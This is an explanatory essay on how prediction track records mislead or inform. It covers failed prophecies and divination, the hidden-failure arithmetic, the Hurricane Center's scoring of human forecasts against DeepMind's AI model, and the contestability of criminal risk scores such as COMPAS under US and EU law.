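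The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* credits Kelly with exposing serious ethical breaches but reports that not everyone thinks he has overturned the study. The theory of cognitive dissonance also rests on many laboratory experiments, so it doesn't depend on this one group. The narrower claim that believers recruit harder after a prediction fails looks weak, since Kelly cites studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses that did not find the effect.

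Whether religious groups usually survive failed prophecies is less certain. Two influential reviews, by J. Gordon Melton in 1985 and Lorne Dawson in 1999, concluded that many do. Kelly replies that groups that survived are easier to find than groups that fell apart, so scholars may have missed many that fell apart. Of Melton's five examples of survival, he found that two groups had broken up immediately, one had lost many members and one was impossible to trace.

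### A simulation of misplaced confidence

Hong and Henrich built a computer simulation to explain why divination lasts, and missing failures are one of its three sources of overconfidence. The simulated people use a method that gives the result they want 10% of the time, and they all revise their beliefs in the right direction when they see evidence.

Each person's belief is a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible they find every possible success rate from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. Roughly, α is the weight of evidence that the method works, and β is the weight of evidence that it doesn't. The person's average estimate is α / (α + β). For example, someone who starts with α = 1 and β = 1 has an average estimate of 50%. After she sees one success and nine failures, α is 2 and β is 10, so her average estimate falls to 2/12, or about 17%.

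A generation goes through these steps:

1. Everyone starts with a prior, the belief they hold before seeing any evidence. It may come from intuition or from what their culture takes for granted.
2. They hear some members of the previous generation report successes and failures, and update α and β.
3. They also see whether those people used the method, and treat using it as evidence that it works.
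4. Each person draws a random value from her own belief distribution and multiplies it by the benefit of success. If the answer is greater than the cost, she uses the method and learns from the result.
5. A new generation learns from this one, but starts again with the original prior.

The simulation repeats these steps until beliefs settle. When α started at 1, the average belief settled at 0.11, very close to the true rate. When α started at 10, it settled at 0.22, and when α started at 20, it settled at 0.34, more than three times the true rate. Nobody hid any failures in these runs. The strong prior persisted because every generation started with it again, and one lifetime's evidence was not enough to outweigh it.

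Copying other people can also mislead. If a cure is worth 20 times what a diviner charges, it makes sense to pay whenever you think the chance of success is above 5%. A neighbour who sees you pay may conclude that you are confident, even if you are very doubtful. In one set of runs, the average belief was 0.092 when the benefit was five times the cost, 0.145 at ten times and 0.136 at 20 times, so the effect did not keep growing.

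The simulation shows that sensible learners can end up overconfident, but it doesn't show how much each cause mattered in any real society. Hong and Henrich themselves chose the success rate and the priors. Even the highest average estimate here, 34%, is far below the 64% that Yi villagers gave when asked how often divination or magic works.

### What silence does to a success rate

People underreport failures for several reasons. They remember what fits their beliefs, diviners advertise their successes, and where everyone relies on divination, admitting that it failed may seem disrespectful. In Hong and Henrich's simulation, beliefs stayed much closer to the truth when people reported every failure than when they hid 30% or 60% of them.

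We can calculate the effect on the reports themselves. Out of N predictions, rN succeed and (1 − r)N fail. If people report every success but hide a share h of the failures, they report only (1 − r)(1 − h)N failures. The success rate among the reported cases is therefore

r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − h)).

With r = 0.1 and h = 0.6, this is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 0.22, so hiding 60% of the failures more than doubles the method's apparent success rate.

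| True success rate | No failures hidden | 30% hidden | 60% hidden | 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 22% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 59% | 71% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 96% | 99% |

Silence about failed predictions can mislead people even about an accurate source, whose apparent success rate has little room to rise. If that rate rises from 90% to 99%, the apparent failure rate falls from 10% to about 1%, and someone deciding how much to insure against a wrong forecast would badly underestimate the risk.

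A reported success rate means little unless we know how many failures are missing. A source that is right 90% of the time and reports every result has the same reported success rate as a coin toss with 89% of its failures hidden. Hong puts the recorded success rate of Chinese predictions of a baby's sex at around 90%, which would fit guesswork with most of the failures unrecorded.

Stories like these can outweigh personal experience. Suppose a woman has seen 10 such predictions, 5 of them correct, and has heard about another 30, 27 of them correct. If she gives every case equal weight, she will think the method works 80% of the time (32 out of 40).

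Incomplete records overstate the success rate of predictions when failures are more likely to disappear than successes. If people lost half of the successes and half of the failures, the reported rate would still be right on average.

### Records that would have helped

The best protection against missing failures is to number every prediction when it is made and give a copy to someone outside the oracle's control, ideally a rival. Alexander could not have replaced a verse under this system without leaving two versions. Numbering also limits how much an oracle can mislead readers by leaving out outcomes. If an oracle numbers 100 predictions and later reports 60 successes and 10 failures, it can claim a success rate of 86% (60 out of 70), but readers can see that 30 outcomes are missing and that the true rate may be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

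The entry should also include a deadline, any conditions and the name of whoever will judge the result. This would have made little difference to Hananiah, who gave a date, but it would have stopped Alexander from waiting until after a defeat to say whose victory he had meant. When someone offers an excuse for a failed prediction, the record-keeper should write it down and still count the failure. Some excuses are true, and readers can decide how many to believe when they see that an oracle needed excuses for 40 of its 100 predictions.

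A strong prior is harder to correct, because no rule about records can stop people from growing up with it. But a record kept across generations can eventually outweigh it. Suppose people start with a prior equivalent to having seen 20 successes and one failure. After 20 predictions with two successes, they will still put the success rate at 54% (22/41). If they inherit a complete record of 1,000 predictions with 100 successes, they will put it at about 12% (120/1,021). The simulated people couldn't inherit such a record, because each generation learned only from some members of the one before.

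The record should list the number of consultations separately from the number of correct answers, so that people don't mistake popularity for accuracy. It would also help to record what clients expected. If the record showed that most paying clients gave a diviner only a one-in-ten chance of being right, their neighbours would no longer take a queue outside his house as a sign of confidence.

Even a complete record of a diviner's predictions can mislead people who don't know how often a guess would succeed, and most of the Yi villagers Hong questioned didn't know. The record should therefore include the success rate of guessing alongside the diviner's.

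Hong found a related problem in Chinese rainmaking, where people judged many rituals separately and some rituals built up good records by luck. Suppose villages try 20 rituals five times each, and rain has a 30% chance of following any attempt. Nearly half the time, at least one ritual will seem to work on four or more of its five attempts. Villagers who then adopt that ritual should start a new count, because they chose it for its earlier successes.

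## Hurricane forecasting: an accurate AI model whose errors are published

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. It keeps a complete record of its failures, which Alexander of Abonoteichus and the Shang engravers did not. Its forecasters can't rewrite a forecast after the event, and each year the Center compares their errors with those of a crude guessing method. Since 2025 the forecasters have used an AI model from Google DeepMind that usually predicts a storm's path better than they do.

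### How the Center makes a forecast

Every six hours, the Center predicts the position of each storm's centre and the strength of its winds at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. Forecasters have about three hours to do this. *Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is too short for the big physics models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. A run that starts from noon observations may finish an hour after the forecast is due. Forecasters therefore use the previous run, shifted to start from the storm's present position.

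They also use blends of several models. The simplest blends take an average. Another, called HCCA, gives more weight to models that have done well and is designed to correct each model's usual bias. The weights matter. Suppose one model typically misses by 60 miles and another by 120, with independent errors that lean in no particular direction. An equal average will typically miss by about 67 miles, which is worse than using the better model alone. Giving the better model 80% of the weight reduces the typical miss to about 54 miles. Choosing good weights therefore requires a record of each model's errors.

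According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), DeepMind's model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and from records of almost 5,000 storms. It doesn't solve physical equations. It takes less than a minute to produce a 15-day forecast, so it can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm. The model works from a coarse grid, although most researchers had assumed that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail. DeepMind says it is still an open question why the model does so well, so forecasters have to judge it by its record.

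The Center tested AI models before relying on them. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of learning what the new models did well and badly. Forecasters began using them in operations in late June 2025, and the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its blends in 2026.

A human specialist makes the final forecast and publishes the reasons for it, often saying which models the forecast follows and which it departs from. Other meteorologists can then criticise the reasoning before the storm arrives and compare it with the outcome afterwards.

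### Scoring every forecast

After each storm, the Center's staff review the observations and reconstruct the storm's path, called the "best track". The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position at the same time. The best track smooths out small wobbles, so it can differ by five or ten miles from the storm's actual position at a given moment. The Center is checking its forecasts against a track it drew itself, but an inaccuracy of five or ten miles matters little when three-day forecasts miss by about 80.

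If forecasters issue a special update between scheduled forecasts, the Center still scores the original. When it compares models, it scores them all on the same set of forecasts, so a model can't get a better score by running only when storms are easy to predict.

The record leaves out forecasts for times when the storm no longer existed as a tropical cyclone. If forecasters predict on Monday where a storm will be on Friday and it falls apart on Wednesday, the Friday forecast isn't scored. The Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 and could score 215 of them at 12 hours but only 64 at five days, so the five-day figures describe long-lived storms.

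To show how well a guess would do, the Center runs a simple model called CLIPER5, which knows how past storms behaved and how the present one is moving but nothing about the current atmosphere. A forecast's skill is its percentage improvement on this baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

In the Atlantic in 2025, the average two-day track error was 53.4 nautical miles for the official forecast and 190.6 for the baseline, so the skill was 72%. (A nautical mile is about 1.15 ordinary miles.)

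The baseline also shows whether a bad year was the forecasters' fault. In 2025, their skill at predicting Atlantic wind speeds three days ahead rose from 43% to 50%, even though their errors were 45% larger than the average for the previous five years. The storms were unusually hard to predict, so the errors of the equivalent baseline for wind speed grew by 65%.

The Center also checks the probabilities its forecasters give, in steps of 10%, that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. They made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but in the seven-day forecasts, patches given a 10% to 30% chance became cyclones more often than forecast.

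### The width of the cone

Past errors also determine the cone on public forecast maps. The Center draws a circle around each forecast position, large enough to contain two-thirds of its forecast errors at that lead time over the previous five years. The cone is the area that the circles sweep out. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle's radius was 39 nautical miles at one day, 95 at three days and 200 at five. Most circles were up to 8% smaller than in 2025 because the forecasts had improved.

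This is a good way to encourage people to trust the forecast as much as it deserves, since anyone looking at the map can see that the fifth day is much less certain than the first. But the storm's centre can be expected to fall outside the circle about a third of the time, and people just beyond the edge may think they are safe. The cone is also the same width whether a storm is easy or hard to forecast, so it doesn't widen even if half the models predict a track to Louisiana and half to Florida.

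DeepMind's 1,000 scenarios could provide a width for each storm. The Center would have to check that width against outcomes too, because scenarios from one model can all be wrong in the same direction.

### DeepMind's model against the official forecast

DeepMind's researchers and several of the Center's scientists published their results in *Nature* in August 2026. They tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024 and found that its three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day ones (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

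That comparison is with other models, but the Center's report on 2025 compares DeepMind's model with the official forecasts, which were already better than most models. These are the average track errors in nautical miles.

| Time ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
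| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

At three days, DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than that of the official forecasts in the Atlantic and 14% smaller in the eastern Pacific. Its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as official forecasts made 57 to 63 hours ahead, which gave it a lead of roughly 9 to 15 hours over the human forecasters.

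The report's summary says that DeepMind did "slightly" better at short range in the Atlantic, which understates a gap of 15% to 18% in forecasts one to three days ahead. Hogsett went further, telling readers that the official forecast was the most skilful, "surpassing any individual model forecast". He may have had a longer record in mind, since the official forecasts beat every individual model in the Atlantic over 2023 to 2025 as a whole, in a comparison that left out DeepMind's. But the Center, unlike most oracles, has published the figures needed to contradict its staff, and its tables show that Hogsett's claim was wrong about DeepMind at most ranges in 2025.

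Some of DeepMind's lead in 2025 could have been luck, as with the Chinese rainmaking rituals that did well in a few trials, but the 2026 season provided a new test. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at the Miami television station Local 10, reported in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that through 6 September DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecast. The two were about equally accurate on wind speed, and the HCCA blend was more accurate than both.

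DeepMind was still ahead on track forecasts in mid-October, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). These figures are preliminary, and the Center normally publishes its full report the following spring. They also come mostly from the Pacific. The Atlantic had ten named storms, only one of which became a hurricane (*Hurricane season wrap-up*, NOAA, 2026), while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes (*NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, Commander, 2026).

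The people who score the forecasts are not entirely independent of DeepMind. Two people who wrote the Center's report also co-wrote DeepMind's *Nature* paper, as did Hogsett and James Franklin, the former Center official who compiled the 2026 figures. This matters less because the forecasts are public, so a rival could repeat the calculation from them and the best tracks. The report's wording also hardly suggests a bias in DeepMind's favour.

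### What the human forecaster still adds

If DeepMind's tracks are better on average, it's fair to ask why the Center doesn't simply publish them.

The Center's reluctance to follow DeepMind's model probably made its forecast worse for Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October 2026. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. On the morning of 7 October, the Center moved its track east but kept it west of both DeepMind's and the HCCA blend's, according to *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (EconoTimes, 2026). Two days later Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. Lowry reports that DeepMind's model came closest to the landfall point of the models compared, and that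 three days ahead it predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main physics models were at least a day late.

The forecasters had reason to compromise, because their two groups of models disagreed and a sensible blend gives some weight to the weaker group. But the 2025 record already justified giving DeepMind's model a lot of weight in track forecasts, and a forecaster who moves only part of the way towards the better model will lose accuracy in most cases like this one.

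Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, is harder to judge. DeepMind had the lowest track errors for the storm overall, but its forecasts jumped around from run to run, while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner for the storm's closest approach to Hawaii, which was the part that mattered. He helped to write DeepMind's paper, so he had no obvious reason to favour the human forecasters.

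Local 10 explains that the Center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts consistent, because officials can't order an evacuation at noon, cancel it at six and order it again at midnight. Track errors don't measure this benefit. But if forecasters think a storm will pass 60 miles east of their current track and move it only 20 miles at each update, anyone who notices the habit can beat the official forecast by guessing that the next update will also move the track east. A model that swings back and forth has the opposite fault, and averaging its last few runs might steady it without human help. The Center could publish both its best estimate and a steadier line for planning, though two lines might confuse people who have to decide whether to leave home.

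Human forecasters did better on wind speed. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the official forecast beat DeepMind's at every range, and at three days its average error was 10.5 knots, compared with 12.9 for DeepMind's. In the Atlantic the two were close. Forecasters owed some of their success to the blends, which they could also consult and which did about as well as the official forecast in the Pacific.

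Forecasters have also been better than models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. For storms that rapidly intensified between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts caught more of the episodes than the models did and scored better on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. DeepMind's model was included only in 2025, so the result is mainly evidence about older models. Dan Brown, who runs the Center's forecasting operations, told AFP that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, which an algorithm's track probabilities leave out. That could explain the forecasters' advantage on sudden changes in strength, but the advantage may not last if developers feed the same data to the models.

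Forecasters also need to know which of a model's predictions to ignore. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its own AI model, which beat the official track forecasts in 2025 but had "no skill whatsoever" on wind speed, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Anyone who trusted its wind forecasts because its track forecasts were good would have badly underestimated some storms. Scoring track and wind separately revealed the weakness, and the errors were regular enough for engineers to correct. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second AI system that learned the model's typical errors and adjusted for them. In tests on 2025 storms, it cut the wind error to about a third of its original size.

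Often we can't separate the forecaster's contribution from the model's. The official track forecast made four days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025 was off by 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, the Center's parent agency. DeepMind's model did about as well or slightly better over the whole storm, and the forecasters had seen its output. To find out what forecasters add, the Center could count how often each track was closer when the official one differed from DeepMind's by more than, say, 30 miles. It already has the data, and forecasters would learn which of their reasons for departing from the model tend to be good.

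### Why the track record is so informative

Hurricane forecasts are easier to check than most. Forecasters learn the outcome within five days, and a busy season gives them hundreds of forecasts to score. Everyone agrees on what counts as a miss because the error is a distance on a map.

The Center scored 103 three-day Atlantic forecasts in its 2025 comparison with DeepMind, but they came from about a dozen storms. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so the evidence is closer to a dozen cases than to a hundred. The small sample may explain why DeepMind was slightly behind at five days in the Atlantic that year. Its overall lead is convincing because it appeared in two oceans and lasted into a second season.

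The forecast also doesn't affect the storm. The people of Nineveh could make Jonah's prediction fail by repenting, but evacuating a town doesn't change a hurricane's path. The Center can see where the storm went whether or not anyone acted on the warning, whereas a court that detains a man as dangerous can't see what he would have done if free. This advantage is limited to forecasts of the weather itself. If the Center predicted deaths, a good warning would make the forecast wrong by saving lives, and the same tables would be much harder to interpret.

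A good record can go out of date when developers change the model. DeepMind replaced the version that ran for most of the 2025 season with an update that October, and by September 2026 it was showing an experimental successor. A forecaster who trusts the new version because the old one was accurate assumes that the update made nothing worse. The model is fast enough to test on hundreds of past storms before anyone relies on it, but the test is valid only if its developers kept those storms out of the training data.

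## Risk scores in court: predictions that are hard to dispute

A court that jails a man because of a forecast may never find out whether the forecast was wrong, and he may have no way to show that it was. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, can check their forecasts against what happens.

A criminal risk score estimates how likely someone is to be arrested again, or to miss a court date, based on what happened to people with similar records. Some scores are simple enough to work out by hand. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use to help decide whether to release people before trial, gives points for nine facts, such as age and previous convictions, and anyone can look up the points. COMPAS, a commercial product, comes with a questionnaire of more than 100 items, and its maker keeps the formula secret.

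### The Loomis case

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only after the shooting, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge cited the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

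Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the scores had violated his right to due process because he could not challenge the validity of a secret formula and because the formula took his sex into account. An expert witness testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment and that courts knew very little about how it calculated scores. The trial court replied that it had used the scores only to corroborate its findings. It said it would have imposed the same sentence without them, but nobody could test this because the judge had already seen the scores.

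The state's highest court upheld the sentence in July 2016. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that had gone into his scores. They allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not as the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely stay in the community. They also required written warnings with the scores:

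- The maker has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores come from data about groups, so they identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had finished checking it on people in Wisconsin.
- Its designers meant it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

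Checking the inputs protects defendants against factual errors. If COMPAS had counted another man's conviction, Loomis could have had it removed, but he could not find out whether the formula gave too much weight to one of his own. The Mambila diviners who testified against accused witches at least had to appear in court.

The warnings are accurate but hard to use. The Harvard Law Review's *State v. Loomis* (2017) argues that they probably won't make judges more sceptical, because they don't indicate how serious each problem is and most judges can't work that out. For example, ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the justices cited its investigation of COMPAS, which found that among defendants in a Florida county who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. A judge who reads only that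 "some studies" have raised questions doesn't know whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it.

### What judges do with the scores

The secrecy of the formula matters mainly if judges use the risk scores. Virginia introduced scores for felony sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to identify the quarter of nonviolent offenders who could most safely avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, so judges were clearly using the scores. But the researchers detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

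Part of the reason is that judges consistently departed from the scores by being lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more. Many judges think young people are less to blame for what they do, so a judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may fully accept the forecast and still think a long sentence would be unjust. In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

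A randomised trial gives cleaner evidence of how much risk scores influence judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes the trial, in which judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the PSA score in some cases but not others for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. The score made little overall difference to judges' decisions or to what defendants did afterwards, according to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

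This is compatible with a figure in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges. The review reports that judges who saw PSA recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but judges can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it. Suppose the PSA recommends release for 80% of defendants, and a judge who never sees it also releases 80%, for unrelated reasons. The judge's decisions will match the recommendations 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Without a comparison group, we can't tell how often the score changed a judge's decision.

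It is less clear whether judges should follow the scores more often. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions and found that 90% of the judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, while the other 10% did better. *Man and machine* describes an attempt to explain such differences using details from case reports. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct.

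In Dane County, however, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the PSA did not make judges' bail decisions more accurate, and that following it automatically would have made them worse. The two studies looked at different courts and tools, so both could be right. A court therefore needs evidence about its own judges and score. *Triage Score* (2026) offers a way to get it, using a randomised trial in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone. It also tries to account for what would have happened if the judges had decided differently.

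### People who leave no outcome

That last step is necessary because courts see only some outcomes. If a judge jails someone before trial, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the outcome used to judge whether a prediction was right.

Suppose a score sorts 100 defendants into 40 who are high risk and 60 who are low risk. The court detains all 40 and releases the rest. This is what would happen if it released everyone:

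| Group | Would be rearrested | Would not be rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with high scores, detained | 12 | 28 |
| 60 with low scores, released | 6 | 54 |

The court can observe only the bottom row, which covers the 60 people it released. Since 54 of them stayed out of trouble, the score appears to be right 90% of the time. Its true accuracy is 66%, because it was right about only 12 of the 40 people in jail. No record will show that the other 28 were jailed by mistake, and none of them can prove it.

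The court's figures would be the same whether all 40 detainees had been dangerous or none had, so the score's accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Better records could not supply the missing outcomes, because those outcomes never happened.

Releasing a few of the 40 doesn't solve the problem if a judge chooses which ones. She will probably pick people with steady jobs or supportive families, so we won't learn much about the others from a low rearrest rate among those she releases.

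Differences between judges can help test risk scores if the court assigns cases at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 6 are rearrested, while a lenient judge with a similar group of 100 releases 80 and 11 are rearrested. If the lenient judge released the same sort of people as the strict one plus 20 more, those 20 account for about 5 rearrests, a rate of 25%. If their scores implied a 50% risk, the scores were too high. This method can't test the scores of the 20 people whom even the lenient judge detained.

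Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime. If someone with a low score commits a burglary and isn't caught, the prediction is counted as correct. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and their high scores will seem justified.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even when the court can see what happened, the forecast may have helped to cause it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In ordinary machine learning, engineers look for the model that makes the smallest errors on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues let the population respond to the model. If θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the outcomes that occur when people use it, its "performative risk" is

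PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here ℓ is the size of the error on a single case z, and E means the average. The model appears twice in the formula because it both makes the predictions and affects the outcomes used to score them.

Suppose 100 defendants each have a 50% chance of missing their court date, and a model predicts this correctly. The court sends a text message and a bus ticket to anyone whose risk is above 30%, and only 20 people fail to appear. Because the messages and tickets worked, the forecast now looks much too high. If engineers retrain the model on the new data, it will predict 20%. The court will then stop sending messages and tickets, and 50 people will miss their dates.

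No single number is right in this case, because a forecast of 50% leads to a rate of 20% and a forecast of 20% leads to a rate of 50%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it best fits the outcomes it helps to produce, so retraining leaves it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if outcomes respond only weakly to the predictions and the error measure has a suitable shape. Here, the text messages affect outcomes too strongly for retraining to settle.

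The court could instead ask for two forecasts, such as 50% without a message and 20% with one. It could check them by sending messages to only a random half of the defendants and comparing the two halves.

A stable model can also be harmful. If a court jails people with high scores for a few weeks, some of them will lose their jobs or homes, which may make them more likely to commit crimes later. The model's prediction of a high rearrest rate then turns out to be right. Retraining won't fix this, because the prediction matches the data. A defendant who says he would have been fine if the court had left him alone has a strong argument, but the score's record of accuracy seems to refute him.

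### Rights to dispute a prediction in Europe

European law gives people more ways to dispute a prediction than Loomis had, although the strongest rights fit credit scores better than criminal risk scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

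EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word used to leave a gap for credit agencies. When a German consumer whose credit application had failed wanted to know how the credit agency SCHUFA had arrived at his score, SCHUFA could say that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice closed the gap in December 2023, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the ruling has led to enforcement. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without consent.

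A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with secret formulas. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025)). According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the court held that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

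NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* describes a proposal by an expert in the Austrian case that Dun & Bradstreet also produce a list of other consumers it had scored by the same rules. The consumer in the case could have used this list to check whether people with similar data received similar scores, which an explanation of her own score would not have let her do.

The GDPR's rights don't apply when criminal courts try or sentence people. A separate 2016 directive covers those courts, and it guarantees a right to human intervention if national law allows a fully automated decision. But a decision is probably not fully automated if a judge considers the score along with other evidence. If a European court followed Wisconsin's rule that a score must not be the deciding factor, the rule would protect the defendant from the score but probably deprive him of the strongest right to contest it.

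Article 22 may change. EU governments agreed a position on simplifying data protection law on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU 2026, *Digital rulebook*). As of 22 October, they were about to start negotiations (White 2026, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The existing article applies unless those talks produce a new law. The Court of Justice also received another Austrian case in late 2025, about online retailers that use automated risk scores (Westphal 2025, *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring*).

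The EU's 2024 AI Act covers courts. The European Commission's examples of "high-risk" systems include tools that criminal courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* explains. *Article 14*, in the Service Desk's current text, requires such a system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. The requirement is meant to equip the judge, and defendants cannot invoke it directly.

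Article 14 doesn't apply yet either. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court could therefore use a tool it bought in 2026 for almost four years before Article 14 applied to it.

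Article 86 of the AI Act is more useful to a defendant. It entitles him to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*). Unlike the GDPR's Article 22, it applies even if a human made the decision with some help from the system.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It isn't among the postponed provisions listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems could also shield whoever uses them. According to an article from the research group AlgoSoc, the right is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already provides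 a similar one. Article 86 also grants only an explanation, so a person who receives a clear account of a bad decision needs some other law to have it changed.

### What would help a defendant most

Explaining a risk score costs little and works best for exposing wrong facts. A defendant who finds another man's conviction in his file can win his case by pointing it out. But if every entry is correct and the explanation shows that being 22 raised his score, he has no error to correct, and he can't tell from one case whether the formula gives age too much weight.

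A second assessment usually offers less. If the second assessor runs the same formula on the same record, the result will be the same. A person who has already seen "high risk" in the file may be persuaded by it. A Zande defendant who appealed to the king's oracle had a similar problem, since it used the same poison as everyone else's. The AI Act requires two competent people to confirm some biometric identifications separately, with exceptions for police and border control. That makes sense because both people can compare the two faces, but two assessors can't observe what a defendant will do next year. A second assessor helps most when she hasn't seen the score and knows something that the formula left out.

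Putting the burden of proof on the predictor helps a challenger most, because the predictor has the evidence. Loomis could not have tested COMPAS on his own, because he would have needed the formula and the later histories of thousands of offenders, which the company and the state could have collected far more easily. The court let judges use the scores with a warning that nobody had finished checking them in Wisconsin. If the state had carried the burden of proof, judges could not have seen COMPAS scores until that check was complete.

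The state should have to show how often local people with each score are rearrested, and how it accounted for people the courts never released. It should also have to show that the score beats a simple baseline, as the National Hurricane Center does with its forecasts. COMPAS might not have met that second requirement. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that it correctly predicted whether defendants in the Florida data would be rearrested about 65% of the time, and that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well. A court could use that formula without keeping anything secret.

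This would spare each defendant from disputing the method again, but it would not settle his own case. If 60 of every 100 people with his score are rearrested, he may still be one of the other 40. He also needs to be able to argue about what the court should do with the score. A 60% chance of rearrest for any offence, including shoplifting, might justify regular meetings with a probation officer but not six years in prison.

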